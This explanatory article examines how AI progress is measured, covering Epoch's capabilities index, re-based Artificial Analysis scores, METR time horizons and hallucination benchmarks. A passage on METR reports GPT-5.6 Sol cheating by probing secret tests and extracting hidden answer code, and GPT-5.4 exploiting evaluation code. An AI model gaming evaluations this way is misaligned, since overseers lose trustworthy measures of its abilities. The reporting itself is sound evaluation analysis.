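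Something similar happens with real data. Ho and colleagues found that their ability scores closely tracked the logarithm of METR's time horizon (R² = 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit). The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, or roughly 13 points on today's ECI. By their conversion formula, this multiplies the time horizon by about 7.6 each year, so largely the same improvement appears as linear growth in the scores and exponential growth in the time horizon.

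The order of the models is the same on either scale. For example, o1, from December 2024, scored 142.7, above the 137.6 of GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model that OpenAI released more than two months later. Stretching a scale smoothly can turn a straight line into a curve, but it can't create a sudden jump or bend. So if the pace did change abruptly when reasoning models arrived, the choice of scale can't fully explain the change. The size of the change over the following two years still depends on the scale.

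But the tests themselves could create a sharp break. In 2024 and 2025, researchers introduced many harder benchmarks in maths, programming and multi-step reasoning, just as developers were building models suited to those tasks. If the new tests separate models more sharply than the statistical fit allows for, the fit will put the newest models too far apart. In the worked example, the same mistake would turn a true gap of 2.08 into 2.77. The slopes of new benchmarks are hard to estimate because few models have done well on them. For the same reason, Ho and colleagues thought they had probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks.

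METR's time horizon may have the same problem. It also comes from a logistic fit to a mixture of tasks, where short tasks separate weaker models and long tasks separate stronger ones. If the long tasks separate models more sharply, the time horizon trend will bend upwards as models move on to them. The two measures could then agree because they share a distortion, which would make their agreement weaker confirmation than it seems.

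Epoch AI's cross-checks address only some of these problems. The daily values make it unlikely that frequent releases produced the acceleration. The maths index gives each question its own difficulty and discrimination, which is more careful than treating a whole benchmark as one question, but it still combines older, easier tests with newer, harder ones.

WeirdML V2 is the most interesting check because it is a single benchmark, with no joins between old and new tests. If the joins caused the bend elsewhere, we would expect a straight line here. Epoch AI's alternative explanation is that WeirdML V2 gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers haven't focused their recent reinforcement learning on working under those limits. There is also only about a year of WeirdML V2 data from before reasoning models, so a real acceleration could have gone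 undetected. The result fits all three explanations, so it doesn't show which is right.

The checks also cover little beyond maths and programming. Epoch AI says the three accelerating measures are concentrated in those fields, where a computer can check answers automatically and developers can easily use reinforcement learning. WeirdML V2 is a programming test too. There is good evidence that record scores in these fields have risen faster since 2024. It is unclear whether models have also improved faster at legal advice or historical research, and progress there may well have been slower.

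### One model on several versions of an index

Artificial Analysis calculates its Intelligence Index by multiplying each test result by a fixed weight and adding them up, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. It doesn't estimate the difficulty of the tests. This method is easier to understand than item response theory, but the whole scale shifts whenever the company changes the tests or weights, which is called re-basing.

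Three successive versions gave GPT-6 Astra very different leads over GPT-5.6 Sol in the week of its launch:

| Index version | Introduced in 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Astra's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | June | 59 | – | – |
| 4.1.1 | 6 August | 60.9 | 61.2 | 0.3 |
| 4.2 | 4 September | – | – | 4 |
| 4.3 | September | 47 | 53 | 6 |

The score of 59 comes from Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). In August the company switched to new graders, which raised scores slightly and produced version 4.1.1 of the index. OpenAI used version 4.1.1 in its launch table for Astra, but Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced that version the next day and had released version 4.3 by 9 September. By then GPT-5.6 Sol's score had fallen about 14 points since August, although the model had not changed.

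The company had sensible reasons for the changes. It dropped GPQA Diamond because the test was saturated. It also wanted harder tasks and more tests with private questions or answers, which developers can't train on. Private tests made up 40% of version 4.2, twice the previous share.

Some of the changes also happened to favor Astra. Version 4.2 cut the combined weight of a banking test and GDPval-AA, on which Astra had lost ground, from 34% to 15%. It also added AA-Briefcase, on which Astra had gained. For version 4.3, Artificial Analysis replaced its command-line test with the harder Terminal-Bench 4.0, on which Astra beat Sol by 19.2 percentage points. That test has a weight of 10%, so it accounts for 1.9 points of Astra's lead.

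About 2 more points come from Astra giving fewer false answers when it doesn't know the correct one. Artificial Analysis found that its hallucination rate on a factual-knowledge test fell from 92% to 51%, and version 4.3 of the index gives that measure a weight of 5%. Better command-line work and fewer false answers therefore account for about two-thirds of the six-point gain in "intelligence". Someone who wants help with scientific programming would learn more from the results of the individual tests.

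Scores from different versions of the Artificial Analysis index are not directly comparable. Comparing Sol's 60.9 with Astra's 53 would wrongly suggest that OpenAI's new model was worse. Comparing top scores across versions would likewise suggest that the whole field had gone backwards, since they fell from 73 to 50 when version 4.0 came out in January 2026, according to The Decoder (2026). Artificial Analysis has since moved to version 5.0.1, which no longer includes GDPval-AA, the benchmark with the clearest decline from Sol to Astra.

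When Epoch AI adds new results to the ECI, it refits all the models together, so old and new models stay on the same scale and individual scores change only slightly. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, scored 154.0 in Epoch AI's first study of acceleration and 153.1 in the September 2026 data. The ECI is therefore the better guide to the pace of progress over several years, while the Intelligence Index is more useful for comparing current models within a single version of that index.

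## The length of task that models can complete

METR's time horizon is measured in human working time, so it is easier to picture than a point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which means little outside the index. If a model has a 50% time horizon of two hours, METR expects it to succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The time horizon is one of the most frequently quoted and misread measurements of AI progress.

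### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks that a computer can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest 30 hours. One three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

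METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and timed them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. Failed attempts don't count, and people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts, excluding the very short tasks. Leaving out failures could make hard tasks look shorter than they are, since the people who would have needed the longest are the most likely to give up. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no human times.

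Next comes the model. METR gives it a scaffold with tools and runs it six times on each task, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Kwa and colleagues used about eight runs). Software and human reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated. METR then fits a logistic curve, the same S-shape that Epoch AI uses, to the successes and failures:

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

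Here p is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Epoch AI infers a benchmark's difficulty from the models' scores, whereas METR bases difficulty on the human times.

Suppose a model passes a 1-hour task in five of six runs, a 4-hour task in three, and a 16-hour task in one.

1. Its odds of success are 5 to 1, then even, then 1 to 5. Each time the task gets four times longer, the odds fall by a factor of five, so β is ln 5 / ln 4, or 1.16.
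2. The odds are even at 4 hours, so that is the 50% horizon.
3. For 80% success the odds must be 4 to 1. The formula gives h ÷ 4^(1/β), which is about 1 hour 13 minutes.

The curve also predicts success rates for task lengths that nobody tested, such as 69% for a 2-hour task and 4% for a 64-hour one. The real calculation uses many more tasks and gives less weight to those that belong to a large family of similar tasks.

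### What a horizon does not mean

A two-hour horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, not how long it can work alone. METR notes that models are usually several times faster than people at tasks they can do. Solving a thousand separate one-hour maths problems counts as doing a one-hour task a thousand times, not as one long task. A real multi-hour task is more like debugging a complicated system in which each fix exposes another fault.

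The human times also come from people who were new to the work. Kwa and colleagues tested how much this matters on a small set of METR's own programming jobs. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code, and the models' success rates matched what the contractors' times predicted. If that ratio held generally, a model with an eight-hour horizon would have a 50% chance of completing a job that takes the regular maintainer about 27 minutes to an hour and a half. An employer who took "eight hours" to mean a day of an experienced employee's work would greatly overestimate the model.

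The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success on any one task can be very different. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original tasks. METR found that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had an independent 50% chance of success, six runs would all succeed on only one task in 64. Most of GPT-5's failures at this length were on tasks it failed every time, either because it lacked the ability or because something was wrong with the task. Trying again would have helped with only about a third of the tasks.

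### How fast horizons have grown

In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In a later revision that includes OpenAI's o3, Kwa and colleagues put the doubling time at 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. The horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, nearly twelve doublings in about six years.

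The researchers also read a sample of failed runs to see what had changed. GPT-4's most common failure was repeating an action that had already failed, which it did in 12 of 31 unsuccessful runs, compared with only 2 of 32 for o1. But o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failed runs, compared with 8 for GPT-4. The two samples aren't quite comparable, because o1 was failing at harder tasks.

METR updated the test suite in January 2026, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and revising 53. The new suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks. METR then compared the doubling times from the old and new suites. The yearly growth figures below are calculated from those doubling times.

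| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Growth per year | Doubling time, 1.1 tasks | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 days | 3.6 times | 196.5 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 days | 4.6 times | 130.8 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 days | 10 times | 88.6 days | 17 times |

The top row barely changed, partly because METR reused its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The other rows changed a lot. Some of that may be because METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, but the gap between retested models also widened. The horizon of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. GPT-5's horizon was therefore 16 times GPT-4's on the original tasks and 59 times on the new ones.

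This is relevant to whether harder tests exaggerate the recent acceleration. METR had added or revised just over half of the tasks in the new suite, and the measured gap between the same two models grew almost fourfold. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty and so measure a slightly different trend. It considers the new suite better overall, and the 130.8-day doubling time falls inside the old confidence interval. Even so, the doubling time of about four months applies to one collection of tasks, and another reasonable collection could give five and a half months.

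Estimates of how long tasks take humans affect the measured doubling time as much as the choice of tasks does. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, they got a doubling time of around 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. This is probably because SWE-bench's time estimates assume an engineer who already knows the code, and they are especially low for the easiest tasks. That makes the weaker models' time horizons too short, so progress looks faster than it was.

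An error that affected every task equally would not change the doubling time. If METR's testers were all twice as slow as typical professionals, for example, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, including those of older models. This partly answers Nathan Witkin's argument in *Against the METR graph* that METR relied on a very small and biased sample of people. A biased sample is a serious problem for measuring what a model can do today, but less of a problem for measuring the trend, unless the error grows or shrinks with task length. The error might vary in this way because the new suite has 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and people have completed only 5 of them. The times for the rest are estimates.

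### Running out of long tasks

METR's new suite doubled the number of long tasks, which narrowed the uncertainty somewhat. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, already describes the expanded suite as nearly saturated.

METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours. In March 2026 it corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from following noise too closely, and the estimate fell to about 12 hours. Too strong a penalty flattens the curve. If a model passes most of the tasks, a flatter curve drops to 50% at a longer task length, so the estimated horizon is too high.

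Those two and a half hours are small compared with the remaining uncertainty. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that the corrected estimate has an interval of 5 to 66 hours. That estimate was twice the one for GPT-5.2, which was released only two months earlier. Lee thinks that Opus 4.6 was clearly better than earlier models, but that nobody could say how much better, or whether the apparent acceleration was real.

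A small example shows why estimates at the top of the range are so unstable. Suppose only two informative tasks are left, one of 4 hours and one of 16 hours, and a model tries each six times. It passes the 4-hour task five times. If it passes the 16-hour task three times, its horizon is 16 hours. If it passes four times, the fitted curve reaches 50% at about 46 hours. If it passes five times, the curve is flat and never reaches 50%, so there is no horizon. METR has more tasks than this, but Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only 5 of the 228 take people 16 hours or longer.

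In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours and an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The Mythos interval lies entirely inside the one for Opus 4.6, but the two models aren't necessarily equal, because both took the same tests and an unusually easy set of tasks would have raised both estimates. For the same reason, Kwa and colleagues trusted the slope of the trend more than any one model's horizon, though that argument gets weaker as models fail fewer of the tasks.

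Cheating then made things worse. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had run in the same scaffold. In one task, Sol hid code in its trial submissions to find out what the secret tests were. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Its horizon depends almost entirely on how these runs are scored:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
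|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

METR doesn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. The standard rule, which counts cheating as failure, probably understates a model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Counting cheating as success is too generous, and leaving those runs out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far ahead of its rivals, so the time horizon added little to that judgment.

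A milder case had occurred in the spring. Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* reported that METR put GPT-5.4 at 5.7 hours under its standard rule and 13 hours if exploiting the test code counted as success.

METR's next major update came on 20 November 2026. In the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

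### Success half the time and success four times in five

Few people would delegate a task to a model that fails half the time, so METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is much shorter. The figures below for o3 and GPT-5 come from tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, and those for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. METR tested the first three models on the original tasks and Opus 4.6 on the newer ones, so the last row isn't directly comparable with the others.

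| Model | Task suite | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Original | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | Original | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Original | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 10.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.1 | About 12 h | 1 h 10 min | 10.3 |

Opus 4.5 set a record with a 50% horizon more than double that of GPT-5, but its 80% horizon was only two minutes longer, so anyone who needed dependable work from the model would have noticed little improvement.

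Over the longer run, the 50% and 80% time horizons have grown at nearly the same rate. Kwa and colleagues found doubling times of 207 days at 50% and 204 days at 80%, with the 80% horizons four to six times shorter. The gap is about twice as wide for the two Claude models, which means their success rate falls more gradually as tasks get longer. Perhaps they had learned to finish some very long tasks while still making mistakes on medium ones. The wider gap could also be partly an artefact. A few broken tasks of medium length would flatten the curve, and so would the regularisation mistake, which METR hadn't yet found when it published the Opus 4.5 figures. Two models from one developer aren't enough to establish the cause.

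The psychologist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of claims about AI progress, puts more weight on the 80% figures. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he responds to the claim that Mythos had "broken" METR's graph by saying that models still have plenty of room to improve on the same tasks at 80% success, and more at 95%. He is right that the tasks can still be used to distinguish models at 80%, and METR has many more human-timed tasks around one hour than around sixteen. But METR reads the 50% and 80% horizons off the same curve, so a shortage of long tasks makes the curve's slope uncertain, which makes the 80% horizon somewhat uncertain too.

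Time horizons can't yet be measured well at success rates above 80%. On the curve implied by Opus 4.6's 50% and 80% horizons, its 99% horizon would be about 19 seconds. That estimate is very unreliable because it depends on the exact shape of the curve in a region where a handful of faulty tasks could decide the result. METR says a proper 99% measurement would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and doesn't publish one. It expects the trend at higher reliability to look similar. Nobody has shown this, but it is a reasonable expectation given how closely the 50% and 80% trends have matched.

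### Other fields and messier work

METR has also estimated horizons outside its usual software tasks. These followed similar exponential trends, but their lengths differed widely. Across all economically valuable work, METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a model might complete day-long tasks of one kind but only tasks of a few minutes of another. A figure such as "a 12-hour horizon" is therefore incomplete unless the kind of task is specified.

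Even within software, METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the model works or whether resources are limited. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both, with no sign of a plateau on the messy ones. This is the paper's most encouraging result on whether weaknesses keep shrinking. An important limit is that even the messiest tasks had to be ones a computer could score.

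Witkin expands on this point by listing ways in which METR itself acknowledges that its tasks differ from real work: they involve no other people or agents, rarely require the model to conserve resources, and seldom penalise mistakes. He concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. I think most users of the graph would say this goes too far, since the same measure separates GPT-2 from GPT-5 by a factor of thousands and ranks models in the order everyone expects.

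His criticism is much stronger against predictions of job losses based on the graph. Models did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts based on METR's chart with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, and finds that the models handle much shorter tasks in practice. The length of task that models could complete inside OpenAI with 80% success also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. This suggests that METR's measurements transfer poorly to everyday research work. It doesn't show that they were wrong, because Naam tested extrapolations from them, and the tasks that employees choose to hand over are not a fixed test.

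The November update included tasks that depend on judgment, and models did badly on them. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to work like this.

METR has also tried a measure that doesn't need a fixed length for each task. Its "expenditure horizon", described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, is the budget at which a person and a model would achieve the same improvement. The model is better value only below that budget. METR tried this measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that people spend about 16 hours, or $2,500, on each 1% gain in speed, but stressed that this figure is very uncertain.

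Six models then got up to $10,000 per run to improve on a record from March 2026. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from August 2025, turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 sped up the training by about 1% and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the models' ideas could in principle go into the project, but that many weren't very original.

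## False answers when models rely on memory

METR lets models run code, check the result and try again, but a model that answers a factual question from memory can use only what it learned in training. If it didn't learn the answer, it can say so or make one up. OpenAI listed invented facts among GPT-4's limitations in 2023, and the newest models still produce them. How much the problem has shrunk depends on which false answers one counts and what total one divides them by.

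### How AA-Omniscience works

Artificial Analysis introduced a test of this weakness, *AA-Omniscience*, in November 2025. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and the sciences (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). An AI agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or discarded the bad ones. One draft asked which case "addressed remoteness of damage in contract law". That could have many right answers, so the agent narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020.

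Artificial Analysis tried the questions on models from many companies to make sure the final set was hard enough, so a model that gets 40% of them wrong won't get 40% of everyday questions wrong. This filtering may also slightly inflate later models' scores. If the 2025 models missed some questions through bad luck, the filter would have kept those questions, and a later model could get some of them right without knowing any more.

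Models answer without a search tool or documents. The prompt tells them that they should answer only if they are confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong. A second model then grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the correct answer is 24.8. A response of "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a response saying that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted.

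If c is the number of correct answers, p partially correct, i incorrect and a not attempted, the three measures are:

- Accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)
- Net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The net score runs from −100 to 100, and an abstention counts as zero. People misread the hallucination rate, which leaves out every question the model got right. A rate of 90% means that the model gave a false answer to 90% of the questions it failed to get right, not that 90% of its answers were false.

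A model's hallucination rate can rise because it knows more. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 30. Its hallucination rate, the share of false answers among the questions it didn't get right, is 20 out of 50, or 40%. Its net score, right answers minus wrong ones, is 30. If its successor has learned the answers to 10 of the questions it used to abstain on and nothing else has changed, the successor still gives 20 false answers, but out of only 40 questions it didn't get right. Its hallucination rate is therefore higher, at 50%, even though its net score has improved to 40.

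A model can also achieve a low rate by hardly ever answering. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that abstained on every question would have had a net score of 0, enough for fourth place among the 36 models they tested. They considered this a rare case, since only one of those models attempted fewer than 65% of the questions. But a summer 2026 leaderboard on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page ranked MiniCPM5-1B first for its low hallucination rate of 1%. Judging by its name, that model has about a billion parameters (adjustable weights), probably too few for it to have reached that rate by knowing the answers.

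### From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51% on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while accuracy rose by 4 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). Both hallucination rates are for maximum reasoning effort.

To turn those rates into numbers of false answers, we also need each model's accuracy. With all three measures written as fractions, accuracy = (net score + hallucination rate) / (1 + hallucination rate). GPT-5.5, the model before Sol, had a net score of 20 on an earlier Artificial Analysis leaderboard, and Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026) describes Sol as a minor improvement on it. If Sol's net score was 21, its accuracy was (0.21 + 0.92) / 1.92, or about 59%. On the same assumption, Astra's was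 about 63%.

| Per 100 questions | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 59 | 63 |
| Wrong | 38 | 19 |
| Partially correct or not attempted | 3 | 18 |
| Net score | 21 | 44 |

These are estimates, but the leaderboard that Artificial Analysis published after Astra's launch supports them. Astra's net score there was 44 at high effort and 43 at the next higher setting.

False answers fell by half from Sol to Astra, a drop of 19, while correct answers rose by about 4 and abstentions or partial answers by about 15. Sol answered nearly every question, even though the prompt told it not to guess. When Sol gave a definite answer, it was right about 61% of the time, compared with 77% for Astra. That is a large gain for anyone relying on the model, and most of it came from Astra abstaining or giving partial answers instead of false ones. Astra still gives a false answer to slightly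 more than half of the questions it doesn't get right.

More reasoning doesn't seem to help much at the highest effort settings. Astra's net score did not improve with more effort, and Claude Opus 5 scored 61% accuracy at maximum effort and 60% one step below. This makes sense for a test of recall, since a model that never learned the date of a court ruling can't work it out by thinking for longer.

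### Rises and falls from one model to the next

OpenAI's hallucination rate had increased twice before Astra's improvement. The table shows results on version 1 of the test for models from three developers, but leaves out some models in between. The numbers of wrong answers and several of the rates are calculated from the other scores.

| Model | Correct per 100 | Wrong per 100 | Hallucination rate | Net score |
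|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39 | 49 | 81% | −10 |
| GPT-5.1 | 39 or fewer | Under 39 | Under 65% | 0 to 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57 | 37 | 86% | 20 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 38 | 92% | 21 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63 | 19 | 51% | 44 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36 | 31 | 48% | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47 | 33 | 61% | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46 | 20 | 36% | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | – | 36% | – |
| Claude Opus 5, at launch | – | – | 50% | – |
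| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 88% | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56 | 40 | 91% | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55 | 22 | 49% | 33 |

Artificial Analysis changed its grading model twice in this period, so differences of a few points mean little. The big swings are another matter.

GPT-5.1's row contains limits because its published results imply nothing more exact. It was one of only three models with a positive net score at launch, so it must have given fewer wrong answers than right ones, and no model got more than 39% right. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* lists GPT-5.1 at 81%, but that is GPT-5's figure. At that rate, GPT-5.1 would have needed an accuracy of at least 45% to score above zero, which no model reached.

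OpenAI's hallucination rate therefore went down, up and down again. GPT-5.5 had a higher rate than GPT-5, but it gave 12 fewer false answers per 100 questions because it could answer many more correctly. That is an improvement for a user who doesn't know in advance which questions the model can answer. GPT-5.5 was worse only in that it was even less likely to say so when it didn't have the correct answer.

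The rate also fell and rose across Anthropic's Opus models. According to Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.7* (2026), it dropped from 61% to 36% between Opus 4.6 and 4.7 with no real change in accuracy, while the share of questions attempted fell from 82% to 70%. If Opus 4.7 had randomly skipped 12 of the 82 questions its predecessor attempted per 100, it would have lost about 7 correct answers, but it lost at most one. So either the new model was good at identifying which of its answers were guesses, or it had learned enough new facts to make up for the correct answers it withheld.

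Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) reports that the rate then rose by 14 points to 50% with Opus 5, because the model answered more often when uncertain, and that its accuracy rose by 7 points. At a plausible starting accuracy of 40% to 60%, that means 2 to 5 more false answers per 100 questions, along with 7 more correct ones. Whether this is a regression depends partly on the user, because someone who checks every answer would prefer Opus 5, while someone who can't check might have been better off with Opus 4.8.

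The change was most abrupt in Google's models. Gemini 3 Pro answered far more questions correctly than earlier Gemini models but launched with the same 88% hallucination rate as Gemini 2.5 Pro (the table's 91% comes from a later leaderboard). Three months later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had about the same accuracy as Gemini 3 Pro on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard but gave little more than half as many false answers.

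In the three largest drops in the table (Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Astra), the hallucination rate fell by 25 to 42 points while accuracy moved by 4 points or less. Knowledge and the tendency to guess seem to be largely separate, and developers can change the tendency to guess in a single update. It can also rise again, especially as most other tests reward guessing. Knowledge has been steadier, mostly rising or holding level from one model to the next, and larger models tend to have more of it. Artificial Analysis thought it unsurprising that Opus 5 had less knowledge than the larger Fable 5.

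The best net score on version 1 rose from 4.8 in November 2025 to 44 in September 2026. At the start of that period, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) noted that all but three models were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one. The model with the best overall score was also often not the best one to ask about a particular subject. At the time, Claude Opus 4.1 led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and xAI's Grok 4 in health and science.

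### An earlier reversal, on PersonQA

OpenAI had reported a similar reversal in April 2025, in its system card for the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. The results come from PersonQA, OpenAI's own set of questions about public figures. The first two rows below are OpenAI's results, and the others are calculated from them, assuming that OpenAI's hallucination figure is a share of all questions.

| PersonQA | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
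|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| Hallucinated | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| Net score, by the AA-Omniscience formula | 31 | 26 | −12 |
| Hallucination rate, by the AA-Omniscience formula | 30% | 80% | 75% |

The share of questions with false answers doubled from o1 to o3. OpenAI attributed this to o3 making more claims overall, and so more correct and more false ones. The figures are consistent with that, since o1 left 37% of the questions without a right or wrong answer and o3 only 8%. But the increase in false answers was larger than the increase in correct ones, at 17 versus 12 per 100 questions. o4-mini gave fewer correct answers and more false ones than o1, because it has less knowledge of the world and guessed anyway. However, o4-mini is a smaller, cheaper model and not really o1's successor, so comparing o1 with o3 is a fairer way to measure change between generations.

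These figures aren't directly comparable to the AA-Omniscience results, even after conversion, because the questions and graders differ. But they show that newer reasoning models were already guessing more often before GPT-5 came out.

### A second opinion from SimpleQA Verified

SimpleQA Verified, from Google DeepMind, is a cleaned-up set of 1,000 short factual questions taken from an older OpenAI test. When Google launched Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it reported a score of 72.1% for the new model and 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The gap to a perfect score shrank by nearly two-fifths in one generation, though the two models had the same hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience. Google also reported 34.9% for GPT-5.1 and 29.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These results are a year old and come from the developer of the top-scoring model, so they are a poor guide to today's ranking.

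They still show how much the scoring rule matters. GPT-5.1 scored nearly 20 points below Gemini 2.5 Pro on SimpleQA Verified, but its net score on AA-Omniscience was positive, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's was negative.

Benchmarks differ in how they penalize wrong answers, as well as in the questions they ask. SimpleQA Verified's main measure, F1, combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. It equals twice the number of correct answers divided by the sum of questions and attempts. For example, a cautious model might get 50 questions right and 20 wrong and abstain on 30, while a bolder one gets 60 right and 35 wrong and abstains on 5. The bolder model has the higher F1, 61.5% to 58.8%, but the cautious model has the higher net score (right answers minus wrong ones), 30 to 25. Developers can therefore honestly report progress on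 one measure while their models get worse on the other.

### How a new grader can change the rate

The model that grades AA-Omniscience answers has also changed. Artificial Analysis first used Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed with human graders better than the alternatives it tried, and switched to Gemini 3 Flash in the first half of 2026. On 6 August it switched to GPT-5.6 Luna as part of a wider update to its Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis (2026) said the effect on scores was small because most models moved by less than a point on the index.

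But AA-Omniscience made up only 12% of the index at the time, according to Artificial Analysis's version history. Accuracy had a weight of 8% and the absence of hallucinations 4%. If a new grader raised a model's accuracy by 7 points and its hallucination rate by 10, the first change would add 0.56 points to the index and the second would subtract 0.40. The net rise would be 0.16 points, which nobody looking only at the index would notice.

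Something like this may have happened to Claude Opus 5. Its rate was 50% at launch on 24 July. A leaderboard from later that summer listed its accuracy as 61% and its net score as 37. Per 100 questions, that means it didn't get 39 right and gave false answers to 24 of those, or about 61%.

A more lenient grader could produce such a jump without a single new false answer. Suppose a grader marks 50 answers correct, 10 partially correct and 25 wrong, with 15 abstentions. The hallucination rate is 50%, because 25 of the 50 responses not marked correct are wrong. If a second grader accepts the 10 partial answers as correct, the rate rises to 25 out of 40, or 62.5%, while accuracy rises from 50% to 60%. Grading may not fully explain the jump for Opus 5, though. At launch, Artificial Analysis ran its index tests with the older Opus 4.8 available as a fallback, and the later leaderboard entry doesn't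 mention one.

Artificial Analysis applied the new grading to all the results on its site, so comparisons within one leaderboard are sound. Numbers in launch articles from before the change may not be comparable with those on newer pages. The 92% and 51% for Sol and Astra come from one article, published after the change.

### Version 1.1 and the cost of caution

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. It removed saturated questions and the 600 it had published, added new ones, and corrected others that were ambiguous or had errors. Most models scored lower as a result, and Artificial Analysis warns against comparing scores between the two versions.

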